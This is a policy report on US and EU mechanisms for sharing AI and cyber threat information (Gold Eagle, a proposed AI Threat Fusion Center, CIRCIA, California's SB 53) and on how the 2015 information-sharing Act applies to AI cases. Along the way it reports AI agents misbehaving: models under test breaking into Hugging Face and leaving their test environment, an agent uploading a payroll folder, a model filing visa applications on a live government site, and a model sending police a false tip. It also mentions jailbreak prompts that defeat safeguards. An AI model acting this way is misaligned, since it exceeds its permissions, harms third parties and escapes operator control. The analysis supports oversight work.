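The White House said at launch that Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and rank vulnerabilities, but it gave no numbers. On 28 October, Gazlay said that the platform was preparing to handle hundreds of thousands of cases. IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* reported that the public CVE list had gained just over 67,000 entries in 2026 by mid-September, with a forecast of 96,000 for the year. Gold Eagle's expected load is larger than a year of published flaws, presumably because many submissions will be duplicates, mistakes or trivial. Gazlay didn't say how many flaws Gold Eagle had confirmed or how many fixes it had sped up.

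He did say that most vulnerabilities "can be safely ignored", and that he needs proof of a flaw's likely impact before telling anyone to act. This is sensible when staff are short. But he also said that his team had used a frontier model to turn a relatively minor flaw that could only crash a program into one that let an attacker run code on the machine. If AI can make minor flaws this serious, Gold Eagle will have to re-rank old flaws as models improve.

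### Doubts about Gold Eagle

Cybersecurity Dive asked security experts about Gold Eagle in August 2026, a month after its launch. Alex Stamos, security chief at Corridor, which secures AI-written code, saw no need for it. He said the private sector was doing a great job and Congress had already given CISA the job of telling people about vulnerabilities. He would restore the staff and industry partnerships that CISA has lost, including its old forum for meeting companies.

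Katie Moussouris, who runs the disclosure firm Luta Security, was more hopeful. She thought a clearinghouse that checked findings, merged duplicates and told everyone affected would have "real value if it is executed well". Her main worry was that CERT/CC doesn't have enough analysts for a programme of this size, and that without more money some reports could wait weeks or months. That delay would be serious because attackers can now use AI to write working attacks within minutes of learning about a flaw. The security firm Mandiant said in March that fixes came an average of seven days after the attacks.

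Moussouris also pointed out that a central store of unfixed flaws is an attractive target. A spy who wanted flaws in a thousand programs would otherwise have to break into a thousand projects. A hub for sharing secrets makes its contributors less safe unless it is better protected than any of them.

Dan Lorenc, who heads the software security firm Chainguard, doubted that many people would report flaws to Gold Eagle first, since most people who find them go straight to the software's maker. He saw it as the place for flaws that need national coordination. He also thought checking for false reports was a somewhat outdated concern, because companies had become much better at this themselves. Chainguard runs Athena, one of several new industry projects that coordinate work on vulnerabilities, and the Linux Foundation and a partnership of IBM and Red Hat run others. Lorenc hoped they could all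 work together. He has a commercial interest in the private projects, but his point about where people report flaws is hard to dispute.

The experts liked Gold Eagle best for the less ambitious job of telling operators which fixes matter. The government knows which industries foreign hackers and criminals are targeting, so it can tell a power company which flaw to fix this week and what to do if the equipment can't be updated. Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, made a similar point in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. He thought small operators and local governments would gain most, because they can't find or judge such flaws by themselves.

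CISA has answered some of these concerns by saying that Gold Eagle supplements private efforts and doesn't replace them, and that anyone with an ordinary vulnerability report should keep using VINCE. That should reassure people who feared a takeover. On capacity, a spokesman for the Software Engineering Institute told Cybersecurity Dive that automation and AI would analyse and rank reports before they reached CERT/CC. Automation can remove duplicates, but analysts will still have to deal with a company that refuses to fix its product. Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* makes the related criticism that most organisations lack basic procedures for handling a flaw once they hear of it.

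On the risk of theft, officials said at launch that they were building a way to distribute vulnerabilities without leaks, but they gave few details. They also said the whole effort depended on the legal protections in the 2015 Act.

### Flaws, not attacks

Gold Eagle carries reports of software flaws, not of attacks on AI systems. AI finds many of the flaws and helps to sort them. The law firm Wiley tells clients in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) that reporting a flaw to Gold Eagle is separate from reporting an active incident, which should go through existing channels.

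In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's models found previously unknown flaws in another company's software, the kind Gold Eagle was built to handle. Reports of the break-in itself, and of why models under test attacked a real company, would have to go somewhere else.

The legal definition of a vulnerability seems broad enough to include AI weaknesses. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* quotes the statute, which covers "any attribute of hardware, software, process, or procedure" that could help someone defeat a security control. A model that reveals a password to anyone posing as an auditor seems to qualify, and CISA could probably receive a report of it if it concerned critical infrastructure. The obstacle is that Gold Eagle's steps assume the maker can patch a confirmed flaw, which often isn't possible for a weakness in a model.

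Warnings about attackers who use AI go out as ordinary alerts. On 30 November 2026, CISA warned of "agentic offensive frameworks", tools that use language models to automate parts of an attack. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports that CISA had responded to numerous incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments, and infrastructure companies, though it didn't say how many. A single sector's ISAC could have seen only some of these incidents, which is a good argument for a hub. The alert also shows that a hub can be simple, because a public message was enough to share CISA's advice. CISA said the tools increase attackers' speed and reach without changing their methods, and it recommended familiar defences such as stronger logins and faster patching.

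A part of Executive Order 14409 separate from Gold Eagle comes closer to combining secret and private knowledge. The NSA's director uses classified tests to decide which models have hacking abilities advanced enough to make them "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Agencies may share their assessments with the developers, but the tests cover only hacking. The order rules out using this process to create a licensing requirement.

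### An AI Threat Fusion Center

Rebecca Hersman thinks this focus on hacking is a mistake. She once directed the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon body that deals with weapons of mass destruction, and now works at GovAI, a research organisation. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026), published on 15 July 2026, the day after Gold Eagle's launch, proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center where government and AI companies would exchange classified and company-sensitive information about dangerous uses of AI, starting with biological threats.

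Hersman supports a central hub because biological misuse differs from hacking in ways that affect what people can share. Cyberattacks are frequent, so defenders know roughly what to expect and have places to report them. Biological attacks are rare, and government and industry have no established channel for warning each other of one. Most of what is known about who might attempt one is classified. A dangerous question about a virus can also look much like a vaccine researcher's, so a developer can't tell from the text alone whether to worry.

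Hersman cites a 2025 benchmark on which AI models outperformed 94% of expert virologists, though she notes that it measured knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* says that models are also improving at practical tasks, such as solving laboratory problems and evading the systems that screen orders for hazardous DNA. Neither source shows that anyone has used a model to make a biological weapon. Hersman argues that the channel has to exist before that happens, because people can't get security clearances and sign agreements during an emergency.

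A body that handled only cyber threats would be badly equipped for biological ones. A conversation about a virus contains no malware to fingerprint, and there is no software maker to send a patch. Publishing the warning could also do harm for years, since the human body can't be updated like software. Hersman says developers can face penalties under export control law for transmitting certain weapons-related findings, so silence is often the safer choice.

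The TIME commentary suggests that warnings about less catastrophic weapons matter too. Someone who asks an AI model for help with a chemical or explosive attack today may be practising for a biological one, and a system that reacts only to the worst threats would miss these earlier signs.

### How the fusion center would work

Companies would send the center suspicious patterns of behaviour, high-risk prompts and answers, evidence that foreign groups were targeting them, and findings about what their models can do. They would not send identifiable user logs or trade secrets. The government would add intelligence about who is seeking such weapons and how. Staff from both sides would analyse the material together and test models on classified computers, basing the tests on real threats.

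Hersman accepts that clearing company staff to see the raw intelligence is slow, and that the cleared group would be small and limited to US citizens, while AI companies employ many non-citizens. She would rely partly on the "tear line", a practice in which analysts write a second version of a secret report that leaves out how they got the information. For example, analysts might learn from a spy inside a foreign laboratory about a plan to misuse an AI model. The version below the line might include only the combination of questions a developer should look out for, so an engineer could adjust the model's filters without learning about the spy.

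Hersman models her proposed fusion center on the National Counterterrorism Center, which brings together material from several intelligence agencies. Government and companies would govern the center jointly. It would be separate from law enforcement and couldn't collect foreign intelligence, and officials couldn't use information that companies shared with it to punish those companies.

That last promise matters because on 12 June the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5, its safeguarded version, over a security concern that Anthropic described as a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement. Hersman says that the two sides had no shared set of facts and made up the rules as they went along. Joint tests might have provided those facts. But the episode also gives developers a reason to keep quiet, since reporting an alarming ability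 could lead to a product's withdrawal.

Hersman leaves a difficulty in the proposal unresolved. If companies never send identifiable logs, the center's analysts can't tell whether a suspicious account belongs to someone an intelligence agency is already watching. A company employee with a security clearance could instead check accounts against a secret list of names, but that would mean giving the company the list. And if the center finds a likely attacker, it has to tell someone who can stop him, which is hard to reconcile with separation from law enforcement. It could pass on a warning without the evidence, but the police might then have too little to act on.

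Other groups want something similar. Hersman cites the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's proposal for a federal "fusion point" for information about AI risks, and calls from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and CNAS for more sharing with AI companies. Their agreement is encouraging, but nobody has tried the idea with AI companies yet. Hersman suggests rehearsing the exchanges with officials and developers before relying on them, which would show with little effort whether engineers find the tear-line reports useful.

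### What each hub would leave out

| | AI-ISAC | Gold Eagle | AI Threat Fusion Center |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status | Proposed by the government in 2025, no date in February 2026 | Running since July 2026 | Proposed by Hersman in July 2026 |
| What goes in | Threat information about AI security, not yet defined in detail | Software flaws, many of them found by AI | Intelligence, suspicious use of models, findings about dangerous abilities |
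| Who may see it | Probably AI companies, agencies and infrastructure operators | The handlers and the software's maker, then its users once there is a fix | A small cleared group, with simpler versions for others |
| What it leaves out | Probably most classified intelligence | Attacks, attackers and agents that misbehave | Most cyber threats, and reports from ordinary operators |

None of these hubs would have all the evidence in the water company's case. The AI-ISAC could combine the developer's suspicions with the failed logins, but it might never see the intelligence report. The fusion center could combine the intelligence with the developer's suspicions, but the water company wouldn't be a member. Gold Eagle would help only if the pump controller had a software flaw. Hersman wants her center to coordinate closely with the ISACs, so it could in principle pass them a tear-line warning,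 but someone at the fusion center would have to notice that water companies needed it.

A government hub has its clearest advantage when the attacker runs an open-weight model privately, because the developer then has no information to share. The victim may notice nothing until the attack begins. An intelligence agency that has been watching the attacker might be the only organization able to give an early warning.

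The hubs do much less for accidents. The agent that uploaded a payroll folder had no attacker behind it, exploited no software flaw and had no unusual abilities, so neither Gold Eagle nor the fusion center would have had any use for a report of it. They would have helped Hugging Face little more. The fusion center might have learned how well OpenAI's models could hack, but it is not clear that it would have handled the break-in. The AI-ISAC could take both reports if its founders count accidents as threats. Andersen didn't say in February whether any of the options in the draft memo would cover accidents.

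## The case for compulsory reporting

A hub can combine only the evidence it receives, and most of it comes from people who chose to report. The 2015 Act protects companies that share threat information, but it doesn't require anyone to report an incident, as JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data* points out. Supporters of compulsory reporting expect that companies left to choose will mostly report cases they don't mind admitting, such as attackers they caught, and leave out the mistakes that other developers most need to hear about.

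A legal duty to report would also protect companies that would have disclosed incidents voluntarily. If only one of three AI suppliers admits that its agent broke into someone else's computer, it may lose customers to the two that stayed silent. If all three have to report, an admission no longer singles out the company that makes it.

The invented numbers from the example of the two rivals can be used to work out how large a fine for not reporting would have to be. A warning there cost the sender 3, and a developer gained nothing by warning a hospital. A fine of 4 would therefore persuade the developer to send the warning, provided the government always found out when it didn't. If the government found out one time in ten, the fine would have to be more than 30, or more than 90 for an embarrassing warning that cost 9 to send.

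Several reporting laws already exist, but they have done little so far. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, notes that the public learned of recent break-ins by AI agents from victims, independent researchers, government evaluators and the developers' own announcements. The weakness of the existing laws does not necessarily mean that better ones would fail.

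### CIRCIA and infrastructure companies

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which became law in March 2022, is the broadest US reporting law, but nobody has to report under it until CISA's final rule takes effect. A company will then generally have 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident, from when it reasonably believes one has happened, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026).

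Whether an incident is substantial depends on the damage it does. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) lists a substantial loss of data or service, a serious effect on safety, significant disruption of operations, and a significant compromise of a third party. An attack that does such damage therefore counts whether or not the attacker used AI, and a near miss does not count.

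CISA estimated that its 2024 proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations in sixteen sectors, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Companies in those sectors that were too large to qualify as small businesses would have to report incidents. Hospitals, communications providers and some defence contractors would have to report whatever their size, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026). If a company did not report, CISA could subpoena it for information, and the government could then go to court. Companies would also have to keep records of each reported incident for two years.

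CISA missed the October 2025 legal deadline for finishing its cyber incident reporting rule, then its own targets of May and September 2026. One cause was a gap in Department of Homeland Security funding, which postponed the spring meetings where companies were to comment on the rule. CISA held the meetings in June with more than 1,200 participants, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026). CISA sent the rule to the White House on 1 October, and the review was still going on as of 11 November. The National Law Review expects the rule to take effect in early 2027.

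The statute limits how others can use a report. Members of the public can't get it through a records request, lawyers can't use it as evidence in court, and regulators can't penalise a company based solely on the report. CISA must leave out the victim's identity when it warns other companies.

CIRCIA comes closer than the other reporting laws to turning one sector's reports into warnings for another, because that is one of its purposes. Hunton explains that CISA is meant to analyse reports across sectors, spot trends and share them with network defenders. To prepare, CISA released a more detailed form for voluntary reports on 9 November, with questions based on ATT&CK. The form should help its analysts connect a hospital's report with a bank's.

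CIRCIA mainly gives CISA the victim's account of an incident. If the rule had been in force in July and had covered Hugging Face, the company would have reported a break-in by an AI agent without knowing whose agent it was. OpenAI knew, but it would probably have had to report only if the incident had also substantially harmed its own systems.

### What counts as an incident in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, covers reporting by developers. It came into force on 1 January 2026 and applies to "frontier developers", meaning companies that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires them to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or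 serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state decided the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Comparing the break-in with the four kinds of critical safety incident in the law shows why.

| Kind of incident | The Hugging Face break-in |
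| --- | --- |
| Someone gets into, alters or steals a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this results in death or injury | The agents attacked another company, and nobody has reported an injury |
| A catastrophic risk comes true, such as a single AI cyberattack that contributes to over $1 billion in damage or to death or serious injury for more than 50 people | No known harm on this scale |
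| The developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or injury | OpenAI arguably lost control, but without injuries |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | The closest match, but getting out of a test environment isn't necessarily deception |

The first row leaves a security gap. If a foreign government stole a frontier model's weights, the developer would have no duty under this definition to tell California unless someone was hurt. Other developers would want to know about the theft immediately, because the thief might try the same method on them.

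OpenAI has since asked for a stricter law. It opposed a California AI safety bill in 2024, but in August 2026 it said the state should require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another company's security and expose its confidential information (Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). That description fits the Hugging Face break-in quite well. A duty to monitor wouldn't itself require developers to report incidents, but they have to notice an incident before they can report it.

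The penalties for not reporting are small. A large frontier developer that doesn't report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). "Large" means annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine is less than 0.2% of revenue. If the chance of discovery were one in ten, the expected fine would be at most $100,000, much less than the value of a large contract. Frontier developers with lower revenue must also report incidents, but this penalty doesn't apply to them.

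SB 53 makes hidden incidents more likely to be discovered, because it bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report violations of the law or serious dangers to the public. An engineer who knows that the company has hidden a critical safety incident can therefore go to the Attorney General. This protection may encourage reporting more than the fine does.

Under the reporting section, whose full text is on the legal research site Counsel Stack, state officials may send a report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. The public can't obtain reports under the state's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also produce an annual report of anonymised, combined information on critical safety incidents.

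The recipients listed in SB 53 don't include hospitals, banks, ISACs or rival developers. A warning could still reach a hospital if the state sent the report to CISA and CISA warned Health-ISAC, but the law doesn't require the state to send it. If the state and CISA each passed on half of the reports they received, a quarter would reach Health-ISAC. The annual report will probably be too late and too general to help anyone stop an attack.

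### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident to the state. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) reports that Illinois's law adds an annual independent audit of the largest developers. An auditor might notice an incident that the company had not reported.

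LaRoche's criticism applies to all three states, which require reports but don't specify what investigation should follow or what evidence the developer must keep. If a developer deletes the records of what its agent did, the state can learn that something went wrong but never find out why. Other companies need to know the cause to protect themselves.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay, and to national authorities where appropriate. Its definition of a serious incident is much broader than California's and includes serious harm to one person's health, serious damage to property, and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

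GovAI's brief says that OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face break-in, which fell below the reporting threshold in OpenAI's home state. However, EU rules don't require an independent investigation, and they don't require developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry. A European hospital would have learned nothing from the notification unless officials had decided to pass it on. GovAI wants developers to plan how to fix the failures they report, and wants governments to check the fixes and make sure the lessons reach other companies.

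### The White House's reporting standards

In October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. This followed Anthropic's admission that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The task force put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, in charge of designing a way for developers to report incidents to federal officials.

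The next day NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of advanced AI agents. They define a "super intelligence control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions, without instructions, that compromise the controls its operator has set, even if nobody outside the company is harmed. The practices also define near misses and set up channels for reporting them to the three agencies.

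These definitions would cover the visa applications and probably the Hugging Face break-in, neither of which killed or injured anyone. They leave out cases caused mainly by an attacker's hidden instructions, because cybersecurity already deals with attackers. The hypothetical agent that uploaded a payroll folder would probably fit the definition of a control incident, but it was doing office work at an ordinary company, and the practices weren't written for companies like that.

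The task force met again on 12 November. CNA reports that Michael described progress on national standards for how developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. The members also discussed how infrastructure companies could report attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences. The administration's account came from a spokesperson and is not a published standard. A group of advisers can't create a legal duty by itself, so its "must" in October has much less force than a statute.

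A federal law could make reporting compulsory. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a House bill from Nathaniel Moran, would give developers of designated models seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous activity (Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*). The department would have 48 hours to notify congressional leaders of the most serious incidents. The bill covers stolen model weights and attempts to evade human oversight, even if no one has died. It would allow agencies to share reports with intelligence and law enforcement, but its main audience is Congress, and briefing Congress would do little to protect a water company.

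If the federal government creates a strong reporting duty, California developers may not need to report twice. SB 53 lets the state accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own reporting rules, if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict.

### An investigations board

Some lawmakers want incidents investigated as well as reported. On 18 November Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would set up a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. The board would look for the causes of major cyber incidents and recommend ways to prevent similar ones. It would have no regulatory or enforcement powers, and its reviews would not assign civil or criminal liability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*.

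Those limits are meant to encourage candour. An engineer is more likely to explain a mistake to people who can't fine the company, much as pilots talk more freely to a safety body than to the authority that could take away their licences. But the limits apply only to the board. If it publishes a finding that a developer ignored three warnings, a victim's lawyer will know what evidence to ask for, even if the finding has no legal force.

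The board would open an investigation only after a majority vote and would have to publish its criteria for choosing cases, as ExecutiveGov reports. That should keep it from spending time on small incidents, but it could also leave a strange failure at a minor company unexamined.

Senator Edward Markey has proposed an independent five-member board that could subpoena evidence. The board would study near misses as well as major incidents and would have to publish its findings, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. His bill would also create a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses. Subpoenas are especially useful in AI cases because most of the evidence is in the developer's records.

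A published investigation can reach every sector at once without anyone having to decide who needs it. It would usually come months after the event, as OpenAI's own findings did. The board would therefore be too slow for urgent warnings but a good source of lessons for people who design tests, though neither board exists yet.

### Lawyers, duplicates and floods

The most common objection to compulsory reporting is that companies will let their lawyers write the reports. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* advises companies to involve lawyers early, so that they assess an incident as part of a "privileged" investigation, whose discussions the company can usually keep out of court. This is sensible for the company, but the engineers' frank account may then stay in the privileged file while the government gets a few careful sentences. California requires little more than the date,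 the reasons the incident qualifies, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. Another developer could not learn from these how to prevent the same failure.

Hoefer points out that a candid report is most useful to others if it includes what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew. A plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same details. CIRCIA addresses this by keeping reports out of court. California exempts reports from public records requests, which is weaker protection because it doesn't settle whether a court could use them. GovAI suggests trying out safe harbours, which protect companies from some legal consequences if they report early and honestly.

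*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also recommends safe harbours and suggests a sort of bond for voluntary schemes. Developers would pay a deposit when they joined and get it back gradually if they took part in good faith. That would make leaving expensive, but it wouldn't expose a company that stayed and hid its worst incident.

Companies also complain, fairly, about duplicate filings. A listed defence contractor that suffers a serious attack may have to tell CISA within 72 hours, the Pentagon within 72 hours, and investors within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026) reports the views of seven industry representatives from a panel GAO held in September 2025. They said that agencies differ in the detail, deadlines and thresholds they require, which makes short deadlines hard to meet. Duplicate reports also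 take up time that security staff could spend repairing the network.

The panel also thought the CIRCIA rule might help streamline other reporting rules. Companies won't have to report to CISA if they have already reported to another federal agency that has an agreement to share the information with CISA. This matters for the 72,000 defence contractors in CISA's estimate that already report to the Pentagon. This exemption works only if the agencies sign the agreements and send the reports promptly.

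Companies also warned that CISA's broad definition of an incident would flood the agency with reports of minor ones, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity On Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). If one in ten of the 316,000 organisations reported once a year, CISA would receive about 87 reports a day. Software could sort that many, but analysts would still have to decide which ones deserved a warning, and the agency has lost staff. California, by contrast, defines an incident so narrowly that it may receive almost no reports.

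It is harder to decide whether companies should have to report near misses. GovAI wants reporting laws to cover them, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes them in its definition of an incident. But companies can hide near misses so easily that a fine would have to be very large to work. A reasonable compromise is to compel reports of break-ins and serious harm, and to invite anonymous reports of near misses, as Markey's bill would. Even a compulsory deadline has no effect until someone notices the incident. An Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip in July, and the company didn't detect it until late September.

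### From a report to a warning

Regulators can also fail to share the reports they receive. A state office that gets a report of a new attack has to decide whether it is real, whether publishing it would help attackers, and whether the developer would object. Doing nothing is usually the safe choice for the official, since nobody outside the office knows there was a warning to send.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | How another sector could hear |
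| --- | --- | --- |
| CIRCIA (not yet in force) | Infrastructure companies, to CISA | CISA's anonymised warnings, which are part of the law's purpose |
| California's SB 53 | AI developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | The state may tell federal agencies, which may warn others; the annual report gives only combined figures |
| New York and Illinois laws | AI developers, to the state | No reliable route |
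| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable models, to the AI Office | Officials may choose to pass on lessons |
| White House standards (in preparation) | AI developers, to federal officials | Not yet decided |
| ROOT CAUSE Act (a bill) | The board investigates incidents itself | The board's recommendations, some time after the event |

CISA does send warnings, such as its public November alert about AI attack tools. With compulsory reports, it would see more attacks and could warn earlier. But this argument doesn't apply to a state emergency office, which has no members to warn and few staff who know how to describe an attack on an AI model.

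Lawmakers could set a deadline for the recipient of a report as well as the sender. For example, the office could have ten days to send CISA and the ISACs a version without names, or to record why it decided not to. That version could be as short as "An agent under test reached the internet through a software download service." Other developers would then know what to check without knowing whose agent it was.

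## Does legal protection decide what companies share?

A US company that voluntarily sends a warning relies on the 2015 Act to protect it from lawsuits and regulators. The Act protects only certain kinds of information, so the company's lawyers have to decide whether the warning qualifies. This decision is easy for a malicious web address and much harder for a clever prompt or an account of why an AI agent misbehaved.

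### What the Act covers

The Act allows companies and state and local governments to exchange "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with one another and with the federal government. This permission applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so they can share even where another law would normally stop them.

The legal definition of an indicator is much wider than the usual one. The U.S. Code (2017) defines it as information necessary to describe or identify any of a long list of things, including an attacker's scouting of a network, a security vulnerability, a method of defeating a security control, and the harm an incident caused. Techniques therefore count as well as addresses and file fingerprints. A defensive measure is anything that detects, prevents or reduces a threat to a system, such as a rule that blocks a certain kind of email. A program that breaks into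 the attacker's own server doesn't qualify.

Both terms depend on what counts as a cybersecurity threat. Under the Act, a threat is an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of the system or its information. Two exceptions matter for AI. Actions that the First Amendment protects, such as lawful speech, are not threats, and neither are actions that only break a consumer product's terms of service. Congress has since moved these definitions to section 650 of the same title of the U.S. Code.

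To get the Act's protection, a company must look for and remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat before it shares an indicator, or use software that does this. This duty covers only information the company knows at the time to be about a specific person. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that companies must also protect their indicators from unauthorised access.

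Under the U.S. Code, recipients must also comply with any lawful restriction that the sender places on an indicator. A Traffic Light Protocol label has no legal force by itself, but a US company that ignores one may be breaking this rule.

### What the protections do

The main protection is against lawsuits. The U.S. Code requires courts to promptly dismiss any suit against a company for monitoring its systems in accordance with the Act. Companies have similar protection for sharing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). The table lists the other protections.

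| Protection | What it does | Where it stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Antitrust | Lets competitors exchange indicators, defensive measures and help with an attack | The exchange must have a cybersecurity purpose |
| Public records | Exempts shared information from federal and state disclosure laws | It doesn't stop a company or a victim from speaking publicly |
| Privilege | Lets a company inform the government without giving up the confidentiality of its lawyers' advice | It doesn't make the underlying facts secret |
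| Regulatory use | Limits regulators' use of shared information against the company | Regulators may still use the information when they write cybersecurity rules |

The Act protects a company against claims about sharing information, but the company can still face claims about the incident itself. Suppose a software company's AI assistant leaks a hospital's patient records, and the company warns its other customers. The hospital can sue over the leak even if the Act protects the warning.

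The limit on regulators has a similar gap. The section on state and local governments bars them from using an indicator to regulate a company's "lawful activity". If the warning reveals that the company broke a rule, its lawyers can't be sure this wording protects it.

### Four warnings under the Act

Suppose a bank finds that one of its computers is sending data to an unfamiliar address. The Act lists attackers' control channels as indicators, so the bank can send the address to a rival bank, FS-ISAC or the FBI. The address may belong to someone whose home router the attacker has hijacked, but the bank can still include it because it is directly related to the threat. The bank should remove the name of the employee who was using the computer.

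The Act's protection is less certain for a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, because it depends on what the safeguard protects. Under the Act, a security control protects a system or its information. A prompt that makes a bank's AI assistant reveal another customer's balance defeats such a control. A prompt that gets a public chatbot to explain how to make a poison may not, because it doesn't harm the chatbot's system or data.

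The developer's lawyer could argue that the user damaged the system's integrity by making the model do something the developer had forbidden. A sceptic would answer that the user had only broken the terms of service. On that reading, the Act's exception for consumer terms would apply if the user had a consumer account.

The developer also needs to know whether it may pass on the customer's words. During the first lapse, Mayer Brown's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* (2025) pointed companies to a Justice Department white paper on the Stored Communications Act, which limits when certain online services may disclose what their customers write. If the prompt is an indicator, the developer can rely on the 2015 Act's "notwithstanding" wording. If it isn't, the lawyers must work out whether the Stored Communications Act covers a chatbot. The developer could describe the trick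 in its own words instead, which would be safer but less useful to anyone testing for it.

Copying a model by questioning it fits the Act worst. Suppose a developer notices five hundred accounts asking systematic questions and suspects that a rival is training its own model on the answers. Nobody has broken in, and each account receives only what it paid for. If the rival had stolen the model's files from a server, the developer could easily call that a threat. Here its lawyers would have to argue that the rival was extracting confidential information through ordinary use. False names or stolen payment cards would strengthen their case, because the rival would then have done more than break a contract.

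Antitrust protection matters most in this case. The developers sharing information are direct competitors, and they may all close the same customer's accounts, which could look like an agreement not to serve that customer. But the exemption helps them only if the copying is a cybersecurity threat. Mayer Brown also pointed to an older Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission policy statement on sharing cybersecurity information as a fallback, but it would leave the developers with much the same doubt about whether copying is a cybersecurity matter.

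The Act probably protects part of an account of an agent's misbehaviour. It defines a threat as "an action" and doesn't require a human attacker, so it suits runaway agents better than ATLAS's tactics do. The software flaws that OpenAI's agents used to reach Hugging Face are vulnerabilities, and OpenAI could share them as such. But other developers most want to know why models under test attacked a real company. That explanation would include the design of the test, the instructions the models received and the warning signs that staff missed. It is hard to call all of this "necessary to describe or identify" a threat.

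The agent that uploaded a payroll folder is an even harder case. It harmed the confidentiality of the files, but it was trying to finish a task, and a lawyer could reasonably doubt that this was an "effort" to harm anything. Legal protection is therefore firmest for an address that may be useless within a week, and among the weakest for an explanation that could help other companies for years.

For its November 2026 report, GAO interviewed officials, academics and companies and held an expert meeting over several days. Several of the experts named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge for defenders who use AI. *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports that experts were concerned that uncertainty over liability was a major reason companies hesitated to share information about AI tools. GAO added that AI-specific threats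 are hard to report because the 2015 Act predates generative AI. One of GAO's 16 policy options is long-term liability protection for sharing.

The Act doesn't mention AI, but its general wording can still cover new technology. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, who heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, said he thinks he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI requires. He would still "absolutely" update them for things like distillation.

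### Two lapses and four expiry dates

Congress originally authorized the Act for ten years and has since renewed it only through short-term provisions in spending laws. The Act has lapsed twice, on dates that Bureaucracy Times takes from CISA's guidance.

| Dates | Status of the Act |
| --- | --- |
| Until 30 September 2025 | In force for its original term |
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed |
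| Until 30 January 2026 | In force under a stopgap spending law |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed |
| Until 30 September 2026 | In force under a spending law signed on 3 February |
| Until 11 December 2026 | In force under another stopgap |

The last date comes from a short-term funding package that DiMolfetta (2026) reported in early September in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

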